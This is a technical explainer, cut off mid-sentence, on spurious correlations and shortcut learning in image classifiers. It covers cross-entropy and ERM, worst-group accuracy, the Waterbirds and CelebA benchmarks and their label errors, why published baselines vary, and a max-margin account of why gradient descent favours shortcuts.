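# Spurious Correlations in Image Classifiers Trained on Coarse Class Labels

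## Image classifiers, class labels and spurious correlations

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Engineers collect photographs that people have labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The procedure does not separate the animal from its surroundings, so the program can learn to rely on anything that tends to accompany a label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which most of the cows in the training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The trained classifier labels green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", so it fails on an easy photograph of a cow on a beach.

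Researchers call the link between grass and the label "cow" a spurious correlation. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for work on the problem, including shortcut learning, dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias.

### From pixels to a loss

To a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per colour for each pixel. A typical neural-network classifier gets from there to a label in two stages. The first, the feature extractor, is a network of many layers that converts the grid into a much shorter list of numbers called features. For the cow example, imagine one feature that is large when the picture contains a bovine outline and another that is large when the ground is green (real features are rarely so tidy). The second stage is the last layer, and it is linear: for each class it multiplies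 every feature by a weight and adds up the results. If $h(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, the score of class $k$ is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k ,$$

where the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ come out of training. A feature can therefore be present in the extractor's output and still count for little in the answer, if its weight is small.

A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

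$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Training also needs a number for how bad an answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$:

$$\ell = -\log p_y .$$

Textbooks often write the loss as a sum over all classes. Only the probability of the true class enters the loss, because the terms for the wrong classes are multiplied by zero (*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, 2025).

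If a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a cow, the loss is $-\log 0.99$, about 0.01. If it gives "camel" 0.99 and "cow" 0.01, the loss is $-\log 0.01$, about 4.6, or some 460 times as much. If it gives "cow" 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, and it stays above zero even when the classifier is confident and correct.

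With only two classes the difference between the two scores settles everything. Call that difference $f(x)$, and let $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. Cross-entropy then takes the form that Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use:

$$\ell = \log\left[1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right] .$$

The margin, $y f(x)$, measures how far the score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. A margin of 4.6 gives the loss of 0.01 from the example above, and a margin of $-4.6$ gives the loss of 4.6.

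The training procedure is gradient descent. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, sets it out as a loop. The program takes a small batch of training examples and computes their average loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which the loss would rise, and moves each weight a small step the other way. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. The target of the exercise is the average loss over all $n$ training examples,

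$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i) ,$$

and the name for minimising it is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. "Empirical" refers to the fact that the average runs over the photographs at hand and not over every cow in the world. Each photograph counts for $1/n$, whether it shows a common scene or a rare one.

### Labels, features and groups

"Cow" is a coarse label because it covers animals that look quite different, such as shaggy Highland cattle, black-and-white Holsteins and humped zebu. Each of these kinds is a subclass. Training data usually have no subclass labels, so the target is the same for a Holstein and a zebu. Whether coarse labels encourage classifiers to use backgrounds is a separate question.

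The core feature, here the animal's body, is the property of the image that makes the label correct. Some papers call it the stable or invariant feature. A spurious attribute, here the ground under the animal, is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

Definitions of "spurious" differ a little. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) defines an attribute as spurious if it correlates with the label but has no causal relation to it. This fits the cow example imperfectly, since cows stand on grass partly because they eat it. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In their example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country are on green pasture and 90% in another, and this variation indicates that the correlation with the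 background is spurious. Under either definition, whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task. For someone sorting photographs by landscape, the grass would be the core feature and the cow the spurious attribute.

A shortcut is a prediction rule that uses a spurious attribute in place of the core feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines the term more broadly, by the tests a rule passes. For example, a rule that answers "cow" whenever a photograph contains a white pixel fails on the training set. A memorised list of the training photographs succeeds on the training set but fails on new photographs. A rule based on the background succeeds on both and fails only on photographs that differ systematically from the training set, where a rule based on the cow's body still works. New photographs of the same kind as those in the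 training set therefore cannot show whether a classifier has learned the background rule or the body rule.

To expose the difference, researchers divide the data into groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines one group for each combination of label $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, written $g = (y, a)$, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Groups where the correlation holds are called majority groups, and groups where it fails are called minority groups. A subclass can span several groups. For example, Highland cattle on grass and on sand belong to the same subclass but to different groups.

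The table compares two hypothetical classifiers on a hypothetical test set of 1,000 photographs, in which 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground. One classifier uses only the background, and the other uses only the animal's body, which it misreads in 8% of the photographs in every group.

| Group | Photographs | Accuracy of the background rule | Accuracy of the body rule |
|---|---|---|---|
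| Cows on grass (majority) | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| Camels on sand (majority) | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| Cows on sand (minority) | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| Camels on grass (minority) | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 95% | 92% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 92% |

Average accuracy is the share of all photographs that a classifier labels correctly, and the background rule scores best on this measure. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes fairly even accuracies across groups for models that rely on core features, and poor worst-group accuracy for models that rely on spurious ones. The table shows an extreme case of this pattern.

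Computing the measure requires knowing the background of every test photograph. In a group of 25, a single photograph changes the result by four percentage points. A low result also does not prove that the classifier relies on the background, because a minority group may be hard to classify for some other reason. For example, people may photograph cows on beaches from further away.

Few classifiers would follow either rule alone, because the last layer adds its features. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a cow-shaped body and $-1$ for a camel-shaped one, let $b$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and let the score be $f = w_s s + w_b b$. With weights of 3 on the body and 1 on the background, a cow on grass has a margin of 4 and a cow on sand has a margin of 2, so both are classified correctly. With the weights swapped, the cow on grass still has a margin of 4, but the cow on sand has a margin of $-2$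 and is misclassified as a camel.

Both classifiers have a loss of about 0.018 per photograph on the majority groups. On the minority groups, the loss is 0.13 for the first and 2.13 for the second. If the training set has the same make-up as the table, the average loss is 0.024 for the first and 0.124 for the second. Average loss therefore favours the classifier that puts more weight on the body, but the whole difference comes from 50 photographs in 1,000. The example also shows that classifiers can rely on the background to different degrees, since the first one uses it too, although this cannot be seen from its accuracy.

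### When the background adds information and when it does not

Shortcuts arise in two situations that need different explanations. A common explanation, that a classifier uses the background because it predicts the label, does not distinguish between them.

In the first, the core feature is noisy. Suppose fog blurs the photographs, so that the visible outline matches the right animal in only 90% of them, on grass and sand alike. In the training set, about 22 of the 25 cows on sand look like cows, but so do about 47 of the 475 camels on sand. A cow-like outline on sand therefore belongs to a camel in roughly two cases out of three, so "camel" is the better answer. With these numbers, the most accurate rule uses the background whenever the two cues disagree. It is 95% accurate on data like the training set, compared with 90% for the outline alone.

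A shortcut can arise here even if the training procedure has no fault. The background carries real information about the label, so any method that aims for the best prediction on such data should use it. The shortcut does harm on data where half of the animals stand on the unusual ground, because relying on the background then gives 50% accuracy, while relying on the outline still gives 90%. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) presents a mathematical model of this type, in which the core features equal the label plus random noise and the spurious features carry a noisy signal of the attribute.

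In the second situation the core feature alone determines the label. The air is clear and every outline is unmistakable. Among the photographs with a cow's outline on sand there are now 25 cows and no camels, and the background changes nothing. In symbols, with $s$ for the core feature,

$$p(y \mid s, a) = p(y \mid s) .$$

The background still correlates with the label as strongly as before, but it adds no information for a classifier that already uses the body. Puli and colleagues call this kind of core feature a "perfect stable feature". In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call the core feature fully informative in this situation and partially informative in the noisy one.

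Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people are of the fully informative type, because the person who assigns the label looks at the object. They make an exception for images in which the object is blurred, where the annotator uses the background instead and the label therefore depends on it. Puli and colleagues count Waterbirds, a widely used test dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, among the tasks with a perfect stable feature.

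When the body fully predicts the label, a classifier's use of a shortcut cannot be explained by the extra information the shortcut provides. A classifier that used the body alone could bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero and would also be correct outside the training data. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from this observation. Many earlier theoretical accounts assumed that the core feature was only partly predictive, so they do not explain shortcuts in tasks where it is fully predictive.

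The distinction between the two is less sharp in a real network than in theory. "Fully informative" describes the photograph, but the last layer receives only the feature extractor's output. An extractor that is too small or only partly trained may represent the outline imperfectly. The core feature is then noisy at the last layer even though it is perfect in the image, so the background can add information.

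### Two kinds of shifted data

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random part of the collected photographs, set aside before training. This assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d.). A random split copies any spurious correlation in the photographs into the test set. Arjovsky and colleagues add that data are not shuffled in nature, and that when researchers shuffle them, they destroy the record of how the data vary from one source to another, which would show whether a correlation is stable.

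Outside such tests the data shift, and they do so in two ways. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, describe both by treating the data as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be a region, a hospital or a demographic group:

$$P = \sum_d q_d P_d .$$

Here $P_d$ is the distribution of examples within domain $d$, and $q_d$ is that domain's share of the whole.

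In a subpopulation shift, the domains stay the same and only their proportions change. The four groups of cows and camels can serve as the domains. If cows on sand go from 2.5% of the photographs to 25%, cows on sand still look the same. Worst-group accuracy suits this kind of shift well because accuracy on any new mixture is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them.

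Koh and colleagues call the other problem, in which the test data come from domains absent from training, domain generalisation. Their examples include tissue slides from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new camera traps. For the cows, the new domain might be a snowfield, or images from a night camera that records no colour. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" does not cover snow, yet the network will still produce a score. The four group accuracies do not guarantee any level of accuracy on such pictures, because none of the groups contains one.

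Koh and colleagues allow for mixed cases. One of their datasets tests on satellite images from new years but from regions seen in training. A domain may also be so rare in training that it is nearly new. *OoD-Bench* (2021) makes a similar distinction between correlation shift, where the same conditions occur with different frequencies in training and test data, and diversity shift, where some conditions occur in only one of the two.

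Papers use the term "subpopulation shift" differently. *Change is Hard* (2023) and Koh and colleagues use it for a change in the proportions of subpopulations, whereas *BREEDS* (2020) uses it for subpopulations that never occurred in training. If a classifier were trained on Holsteins and tested on Highland cattle, both labeled "cow", it would face a subpopulation shift in the *BREEDS* sense, but Koh and colleagues would treat the Highland cattle as a new domain.

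## The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments

The cows and camels were a hypothetical example. To measure the same failure in a real network, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images in which they could set the correlation between bird and background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) describes it as the most commonly used benchmark for spurious correlations, and papers from 2026 still report results on it. The same team ran a parallel experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour and gender are already correlated.

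### Building Waterbirds

The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species label and a segmentation mask, which marks the bird's pixels.

Sagawa and colleagues first merged the 200 species into two classes. The waterbird class contained seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and the species they counted as waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other species became a landbird, so hummingbirds and crows have the same label. Kingfishers are also labeled landbirds, which a birdwatcher might dispute.

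Next they used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto an image from Places, a large database of scene photographs. The water scenes came from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and the land scenes from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 5% on land, and reversed these proportions for landbirds.

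Waterbirds keeps CUB's official split, which *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) gives as 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs. A random fifth of the training photographs became a validation set for choosing settings such as the length of training, leaving 4,795 to train on. In the validation and test sets, half of each class stands on water and half on land, so that the rare groups are large enough for reliable estimates. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training set, so if 95% of them stood on water, as in training, a validation set of 1,199 photographs would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. With balanced backgrounds, it has about 140.

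*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the sizes of the four training groups. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that sees only the background and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land.

| Group | Training photographs | Share of training set | Background-only accuracy |
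|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

This classifier correctly labels 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs, or 95.0%. On the test set, it correctly labels half of each class, so its accuracy is 50% regardless of the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

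### The result for an ordinary network

Sagawa and colleagues used plain ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, starting from weights pretrained to classify other photographs. After 300 passes through the Waterbirds training set, the network classified every training photograph correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

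The 97.3% is not the share of test photographs that the network got right. Because the test backgrounds are balanced and the training backgrounds are not, the team measured the accuracy on each test group and then weighted the four results by the groups' shares of the training set:

$$\text{average} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g ,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training photographs in group $g$. The result estimates how the network would do on new data with the same make-up as the training data. The two minority groups together carry only 5% of the weight. A classifier that got every majority photograph right and 60% of both minority groups would have a weighted average of 98%, but would label only 80% of the balanced test photographs correctly. The background-only classifier would have a weighted average of 95%. An average of 97.3% is therefore 2.3 points better than a rule that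 ignores the bird.

The background may not explain the 60.0% worst-group accuracy, because waterbirds on land also belong to the rarer class, and a network that favours "landbird" in general would do badly on them anyway. A rough check of the published figures indicates that waterbirds on land were the worst group. Waterbirds on water carry 22% of the weight in the average, so if only 60% of them were classified correctly, the average could not exceed about 91%, which is below the reported figure. The same argument applies more strongly to landbirds on land, so the worst group must be one of the minority groups. A second ERM run from the same paper, with tuned settings, had a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% with a binomial standard deviation of 1.9 points, which corresponds to a group of about 640 test photographs. That is roughly half of the test set's waterbirds, while half of its landbirds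 would be more than 2,000.

So the worst group is very probably waterbirds on land. In the first run, this group accounts for about 0.5 of the 2.7 points of error in the weighted average. Even if waterbirds on water caused all of the remaining 2.2 points, the network would have classified about 90% of them correctly. The two groups contain the same kinds of bird, so it is hard to attribute a difference in accuracy of at least 30 points to anything but the background.

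The network also uses the bird, since a rule based only on the background would score 0% on this group. It resembles the classifier in the earlier example whose last layer put a large weight on the background and a smaller one on the body. That example does not explain the perfect training accuracy. The network learned to label the 56 exceptions correctly, but in a way that often fails on new birds from the same group.

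### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

In CelebA, the task is to distinguish blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The training set has 162,770 portraits, of which 1,387 (0.85%) show blond men. Labeling every portrait of a man as dark-haired would be wrong for only those 1,387 portraits.

Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network for 50 passes through the data. Its training accuracy reached 99.9% even in the worst group. On the test set, it scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst group, blond men. It labeled most of them dark-haired, which is worse than the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing.

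The team used CelebA's photographs, labels and official split as they found them. Because they did not construct the correlation, the result counters the suspicion that the failure on Waterbirds is an artifact of its composite images. It also shows that the spurious attribute need not be in the background. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) points out that a method that discards the background would not help where the spurious feature is part of the face.

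Because the correlation in CelebA occurs naturally, the experiment gives weaker evidence than Waterbirds about why accuracy is low. Waterbirds allows a comparison of the same species on two backgrounds, but CelebA has no portraits of the same hair on people of different genders. Blond men may have shorter hair, or hair closer to the border between blond and brown, and either difference would lower accuracy on them even if the classifier did not rely on gender. The test set also has only about 180 blond men, a number implied by the tuned ERM run's worst-group accuracy of 47.8% and standard deviation of 3.7 points.

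*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names two minority groups for Waterbirds but only one for CelebA. In CelebA, being a man is strong evidence of dark hair, but being a woman is much weaker evidence of hair color, so the network still has to look at women's hair.

The smallest CelebA group has about 25 times as many training photographs as the smallest Waterbirds group, but the network still does worse on it. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ in difficulty, but it counts against the idea that the 56 examples in the Waterbirds group were simply too few and that about a thousand would have been enough. The two groups make up similar shares of their training sets, 0.85% for CelebA and 1.2% for Waterbirds.

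### Weaknesses of the benchmark

The most visible artificial feature of Waterbirds is that the birds are pasted onto their backgrounds. This produces scenes that photographers would rarely find, such as a puffin in a bamboo forest, and the edges of the cut-out may help a network find the bird. The 60.0% figure therefore doesn't estimate how well a bird classifier would perform in the field. But pasting gives experimenters control over the background, so they can ensure that the scene isn't part of what makes a label correct. Sagawa and colleagues also released scripts that let others change the backgrounds or the group sizes.

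WATERBIRD-EDIT, the dataset in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), keeps the original CUB photographs whole and uses an image-text model to judge whether water is visible in each. It collects photographs that image-text models misclassified. Of the 208 waterbirds in its test set, 190 had no visible water behind them, compared with 93 in a set of 208 other photographs of the same species. The misclassified landbirds were not correspondingly more likely to have water behind them, so the dataset supports the pattern only for waterbirds.

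The pretrained weights raise a different problem. In the software library the team used, they come from ImageNet, a large, general photograph collection that includes many kinds of bird. The network therefore had features for birds, and probably for lakes and forests, before it was trained on Waterbirds. The experiment helps show how a network combines such existing features when it learns a new task, but it provides little evidence about whether a network trained from scratch would form good bird features at all while a background cue is available. In defence of the choice, practitioners usually start from pretrained weights too, and 4,795 photographs are few for training a network of this size from scratch.

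A third objection is that the validation set has balanced backgrounds and known group labels, so anyone who tunes a method on it uses information that a real project would rarely have. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted stable settings for comparing training methods and expected tuning to be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. The objection applies even to researchers who ignore the group labels and look only at overall validation accuracy. Half of the validation photographs break the correlation, so a classifier that uses only the background scores 50% overall, and choosing the model with the highest accuracy favours models that use the bird.

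The minority groups are small but strongly affect worst-group accuracy. Some researchers use a stricter version of the dataset, which *AIM* (2025) calls Waterbirds-100%, where every training bird appears on its usual background. Roder and Schweighofer trained the same network with and without the 240 minority photographs, and ERM's worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with them and 33.4% without them. Removing a twentieth of the training set thus lowered accuracy on the worst group by about 40 points, so results on Waterbirds will be sensitive to which photographs are in that twentieth and whether their labels are right.

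### Errors in the labels

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found two faults in the Waterbirds dataset. Some of the Places scenes already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could show both a landbird and a waterbird. Some landbird species were also labelled "waterbird", which the team attributed to similar species names. They removed the pictures with extra birds by hand and corrected the mislabelled species.

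The species list of WATERBIRD-EDIT suggests how the second fault may have arisen. It marks three landbirds as "water": the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee. These are the only landbirds in the list whose names contain the letters "tern", so a text search for terns would pick them out. Neither paper gives this explanation, and the 2026 list may not be a copy of the Waterbirds labels, but the group sizes also support it. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and Waterbirds uses four fifths of them. The 43 species that fit the definition of a waterbird would supply about 1,030 training photographs. Adding the three extra species raises the figure to about 1,100, close to the actual 1,113.

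The three species would contribute about 87 photographs to the test set. About half would show the birds on land, making up about 7% of the waterbirds-on-land group. These are especially hard for a network to classify correctly, because the birds look like landbirds and stand in a forest but are labeled "waterbird". At worst, they would lower the worst-group accuracy by about seven points, a real distortion but much smaller than the 40-point error in this group.

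Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM on their corrected dataset, which they present as a rise from the published 60%. The corrections probably do not account for the whole rise, because the two figures come from different training runs by different teams, and other researchers have obtained values well above 60% with ordinary training and no mention of a correction. A rerun on the uncorrected data with identical settings would show how much the corrections contributed. Even so, 80.8% is a much milder failure than 60%, and it leaves less for repair methods such as group DRO to improve.

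If every towhee in Waterbirds is labeled a "waterbird", the label is odd, but the bird still fully determines it, and a network could learn it. A second bird in the background undermines the claim that the bird fully determines the label, because the picture then doesn't show which of the two birds the label refers to.

CUB's species labels also contain errors, at a rate of about 4% according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*. Most of these should not affect the waterbird and landbird labels, because annotators tend to confuse similar species. For example, a Herring Gull mislabeled as a Western Gull is still correctly labeled a waterbird.

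The original version remains in use. In 2026 Jo and colleagues still list mislabelled examples as a known property of the standard benchmark.

### Spawrious and MetaShift

Later datasets address some of these complaints. Spawrious, which Lynch and colleagues released in 2023, uses a text-to-image diffusion model to produce pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of surroundings. The model generates dog and scene together, so there is no cut edge from pasting. Spawrious also goes beyond the two-by-two design. In its one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own typical background in training. In its many-to-many tasks, several breeds share several backgrounds, so the background narrows down the breed without determining it. The groups in the test set can differ from those in training, which makes the test harder than one that changes only their proportions. However, the generator may leave regularities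 of its own in the pictures, and these are harder to inspect than the outline of a mask.

In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) adapted the Spawrious generator to make Pawrious, a dataset with two coarse classes, companion dogs and working dogs. In training, 90% of the companion dogs appear in snow and 90% of the working dogs in jungle. A classifier that used only the background would score 90% on this training set, compared with 95% on Waterbirds, so Pawrious has twice the share of exceptions.

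MetaShift (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts natural photographs by the context in which an object appears. In the usual test, the classes are cats and dogs and the contexts are indoor and outdoor scenes. Because the photographs are natural, the researcher is limited to the combinations people photographed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list an average accuracy of 91.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 82.6% for ERM on MetaShift. That gap of about nine points is smaller than the one on Waterbirds or CelebA in the same comparison. The strength of the correlation also differs between the datasets, so the smaller gap does not show that classifiers are less prone to rely on natural backgrounds than on pasted ones.

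### Why published baselines differ

Ordinary training on Waterbirds has no single agreed score. The table gives ERM results from the original paper and from later ones.

| Source | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, trained to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
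| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, corrected labels | 94.0% | 80.8% | | |
| Park and colleagues | 84.1% | 69.1% | 95.1% | 62.6% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 93.6% | 74.9% | | |
| Jo and colleagues | 97.3% | 62.6% | 94.9% | 47.7% |

Excluding the corrected dataset, worst-group accuracy spans 15 points on Waterbirds and more than 20 on CelebA. The figures from Jo and colleagues are close to the tuned results of 2019. The others are higher, although all the Waterbirds experiments in the table used the same type of network. The 2025 paper by Park and colleagues took its ERM row from a 2023 benchmark study by Yang and colleagues, so that row describes older experiments.

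Much of the spread probably comes from differences in when training was stopped. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7% after one pass through the data and 60.0% after 300. Roder and Schweighofer stopped at the point with the best overall validation accuracy. On a balanced validation set, this favors models that do well on the minority groups, so their 74.9% reflects ordinary training plus some help from the validation data. Balance cannot fully explain the spread, however, because published baselines also vary on CelebA, whose validation set keeps its natural proportions.

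Chance also affects the results. Roder and Schweighofer report a standard deviation of 3.3 points over five runs, and the row in Park and colleagues has an uncertainty of 4.7 points, so two runs with identical settings can easily differ by five points.

The averages are not all calculated the same way. The 97.3% from 2019 is weighted by the training proportions. Roder and Schweighofer report the plain share of test photographs classified correctly, because some of their test sets contain groups that are absent from training and would get zero weight. Plain averages are lower, since half of the test birds appear on the unusual background. The 84.1% in Park and colleagues is so far below the 2019 figure that it is probably a plain average too. A reader who compared the two columns without knowing this might conclude that networks had become worse on average but better in the worst group.

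The apparent improvement from a repair method can depend more on the choice of baseline than on the method. For example, a worst-group accuracy of 85% on Waterbirds is 25 points above the original ERM result but 10 points above the 2026 ERM result.

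## Why cross-entropy can prefer the shortcut when the right feature is enough

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to convergence on Waterbirds, and it relied on the background even though the bird's body alone determines the label. Many classifiers, including one that used only the body, could have reached a training loss equally close to zero, so the loss does not show which one training produced. Puli and colleagues attribute the reliance on the background to how gradient descent on cross-entropy selects among these classifiers.

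### A small model of the problem

Puli and colleagues replace the photographs with lists of random numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each example has $d$ inputs:

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \delta\,] .$$

The first input is the shortcut. The attribute $z$ equals the label with probability $\rho$ and is its opposite otherwise, and a constant $B > 1$ makes this input large. The team included $B$ to reflect the observation that networks usually learn shortcuts first. The second input is the core feature, an exact copy of the label. The remaining $d-2$ inputs, $\delta$, are noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. They carry no information about the label, but they differ between examples, as incidental details do between photographs.

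A linear classifier computes the score $f(x) = w_z B z + w_y y + w_e \cdot \delta$. If $w_y$ is positive and every other weight is zero, the classifier labels all data of this kind correctly, whatever $\rho$ is.

The team trained such a classifier with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples, with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$. They tested it on 1,000 examples with $\rho = 0.1$, where the shortcut usually points to the wrong label. Training accuracy was 100% and the training loss fell to about $10^{-9}$. Test accuracy stayed below 40%, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the data.

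Puli and colleagues divide the examples into a shortcut group, where the shortcut matches the label, and a leftover group, where it doesn't. The training set has roughly 100 leftover examples. On new data, the classifier was right on about 90% of the shortcut group and about 30% of the leftover group. The two groups correspond to the majority and minority groups in Waterbirds.

We can estimate the weights from those two percentages. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount to the score, with standard deviation $\lVert w_e \rVert$. The 90% accuracy when the core feature and the shortcut agree means that their contributions add up to about 1.28 standard deviations. The 30% accuracy when they disagree means that the core contribution minus the shortcut contribution is about $-0.52$. So the core feature contributes about 0.38 and the shortcut about 0.90, more than twice as much. Both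 are smaller than the noise's standard deviation. The noise helped the classifier fit the training exceptions, which the shortcut gets wrong, but it is useless on new data.

### Why gradient descent leads to the largest margin

Suppose a linear classifier has every training example on the correct side of its decision boundary. Doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimises the loss. Under gradient descent the weights keep growing, but their direction (the ratios between them) converges.

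For a large margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$. An example with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.0067, and one with a margin of 10 has a loss of 0.000045, about 150 times less. The examples with the smallest margins therefore supply nearly all of the gradient, and their share rises as the weights grow. In the limit, the direction is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. Soudry and colleagues proved this in 2018 for data that a linear classifier can separate, and Puli and colleagues build on their theorem. An equivalent description fixes the smallest margin at 1 and looks for the shortest list of weights that achieves it:

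$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i .$$

The squared norm $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and it acts as a penalty. It treats weights on the core feature, the shortcut and the noise the same way, so the only difference that matters is how much margin each adds for a given increase in the norm.

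### What each strategy costs

A hypothetical case shows how unequal the requirements can be. It has 1,000 training examples with $k = 5$ exceptions, $d = 3{,}000$ noise inputs and $B = 100$.

Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1. Every example then has a margin of 1, and the squared norm is 1.

The alternative starts from the shortcut. Because this input is 100 times as large, a weight of 1/100 gives the 995 majority examples a margin of 1, at a squared norm of only $1/B^2 = 0.0001$. The five exceptions now have a margin of $-1$, so the noise weights have to add 2 to each of them. One way to do this is to add up the noise of the exceptions themselves, each multiplied by its label, and scale the sum:

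$$w_e = \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{exceptions}} y_i \delta_i .$$

A list of $d$ random numbers of this kind has a squared length of about $d$, and two independent lists are nearly perpendicular. Each exception therefore gains about $\gamma d$ from its own noise and almost nothing from that of the others. Setting $\gamma = 2/d$ gives the required 2. The squared norm of these weights is about $\gamma^2 k d = 4k/d$, so the total is

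$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d} = 0.0001 + 0.0067 \approx 0.007 .$$

The table gives the margins under the two strategies. For new exceptions it leaves out the small random contribution of the noise.

| Strategy | Majority examples | Training exceptions | New exceptions | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut plus noise | 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 | 0.007 |

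The figure of 0.007 is slightly too low, because the noise lists are not exactly perpendicular. The noise weights also shift the score of each majority example at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the worst-affected of the 995 examples would lose about 0.26. Raising the shortcut weight by a third and the noise weights by about a fifth brings every margin back to at least 1. The squared norm is then about 0.010, still a hundredth of what using the core feature requires.

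When both classifiers have a norm of 1, the core-only classifier has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31 on every training example. The classifier that uses the shortcut has a smallest margin of about 10 and a loss of at most 0.00005 on each training example, but it misclassifies almost every new exception.

A classifier can also mix the two strategies. Let the shortcut contribute $a$ to the margin of a majority example and the core feature $1-a$. An exception then gets $1-2a$ from the two together, and the noise has to add $2a$. With $q = 1/B^2 + 4k/d$, the squared norm is $(1-a)^2 + q a^2$, which is lowest at

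$$a = \frac{1}{1+q} .$$

In this approximation, the shortcut outweighs the core feature whenever $q$ is below 1. With $q = 0.007$, the core feature supplies less than 1% of the margin.

### The theorem and its reach

Puli and colleagues prove a general version as their Theorem 1. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, for more than $N_0$ training examples and under the conditions

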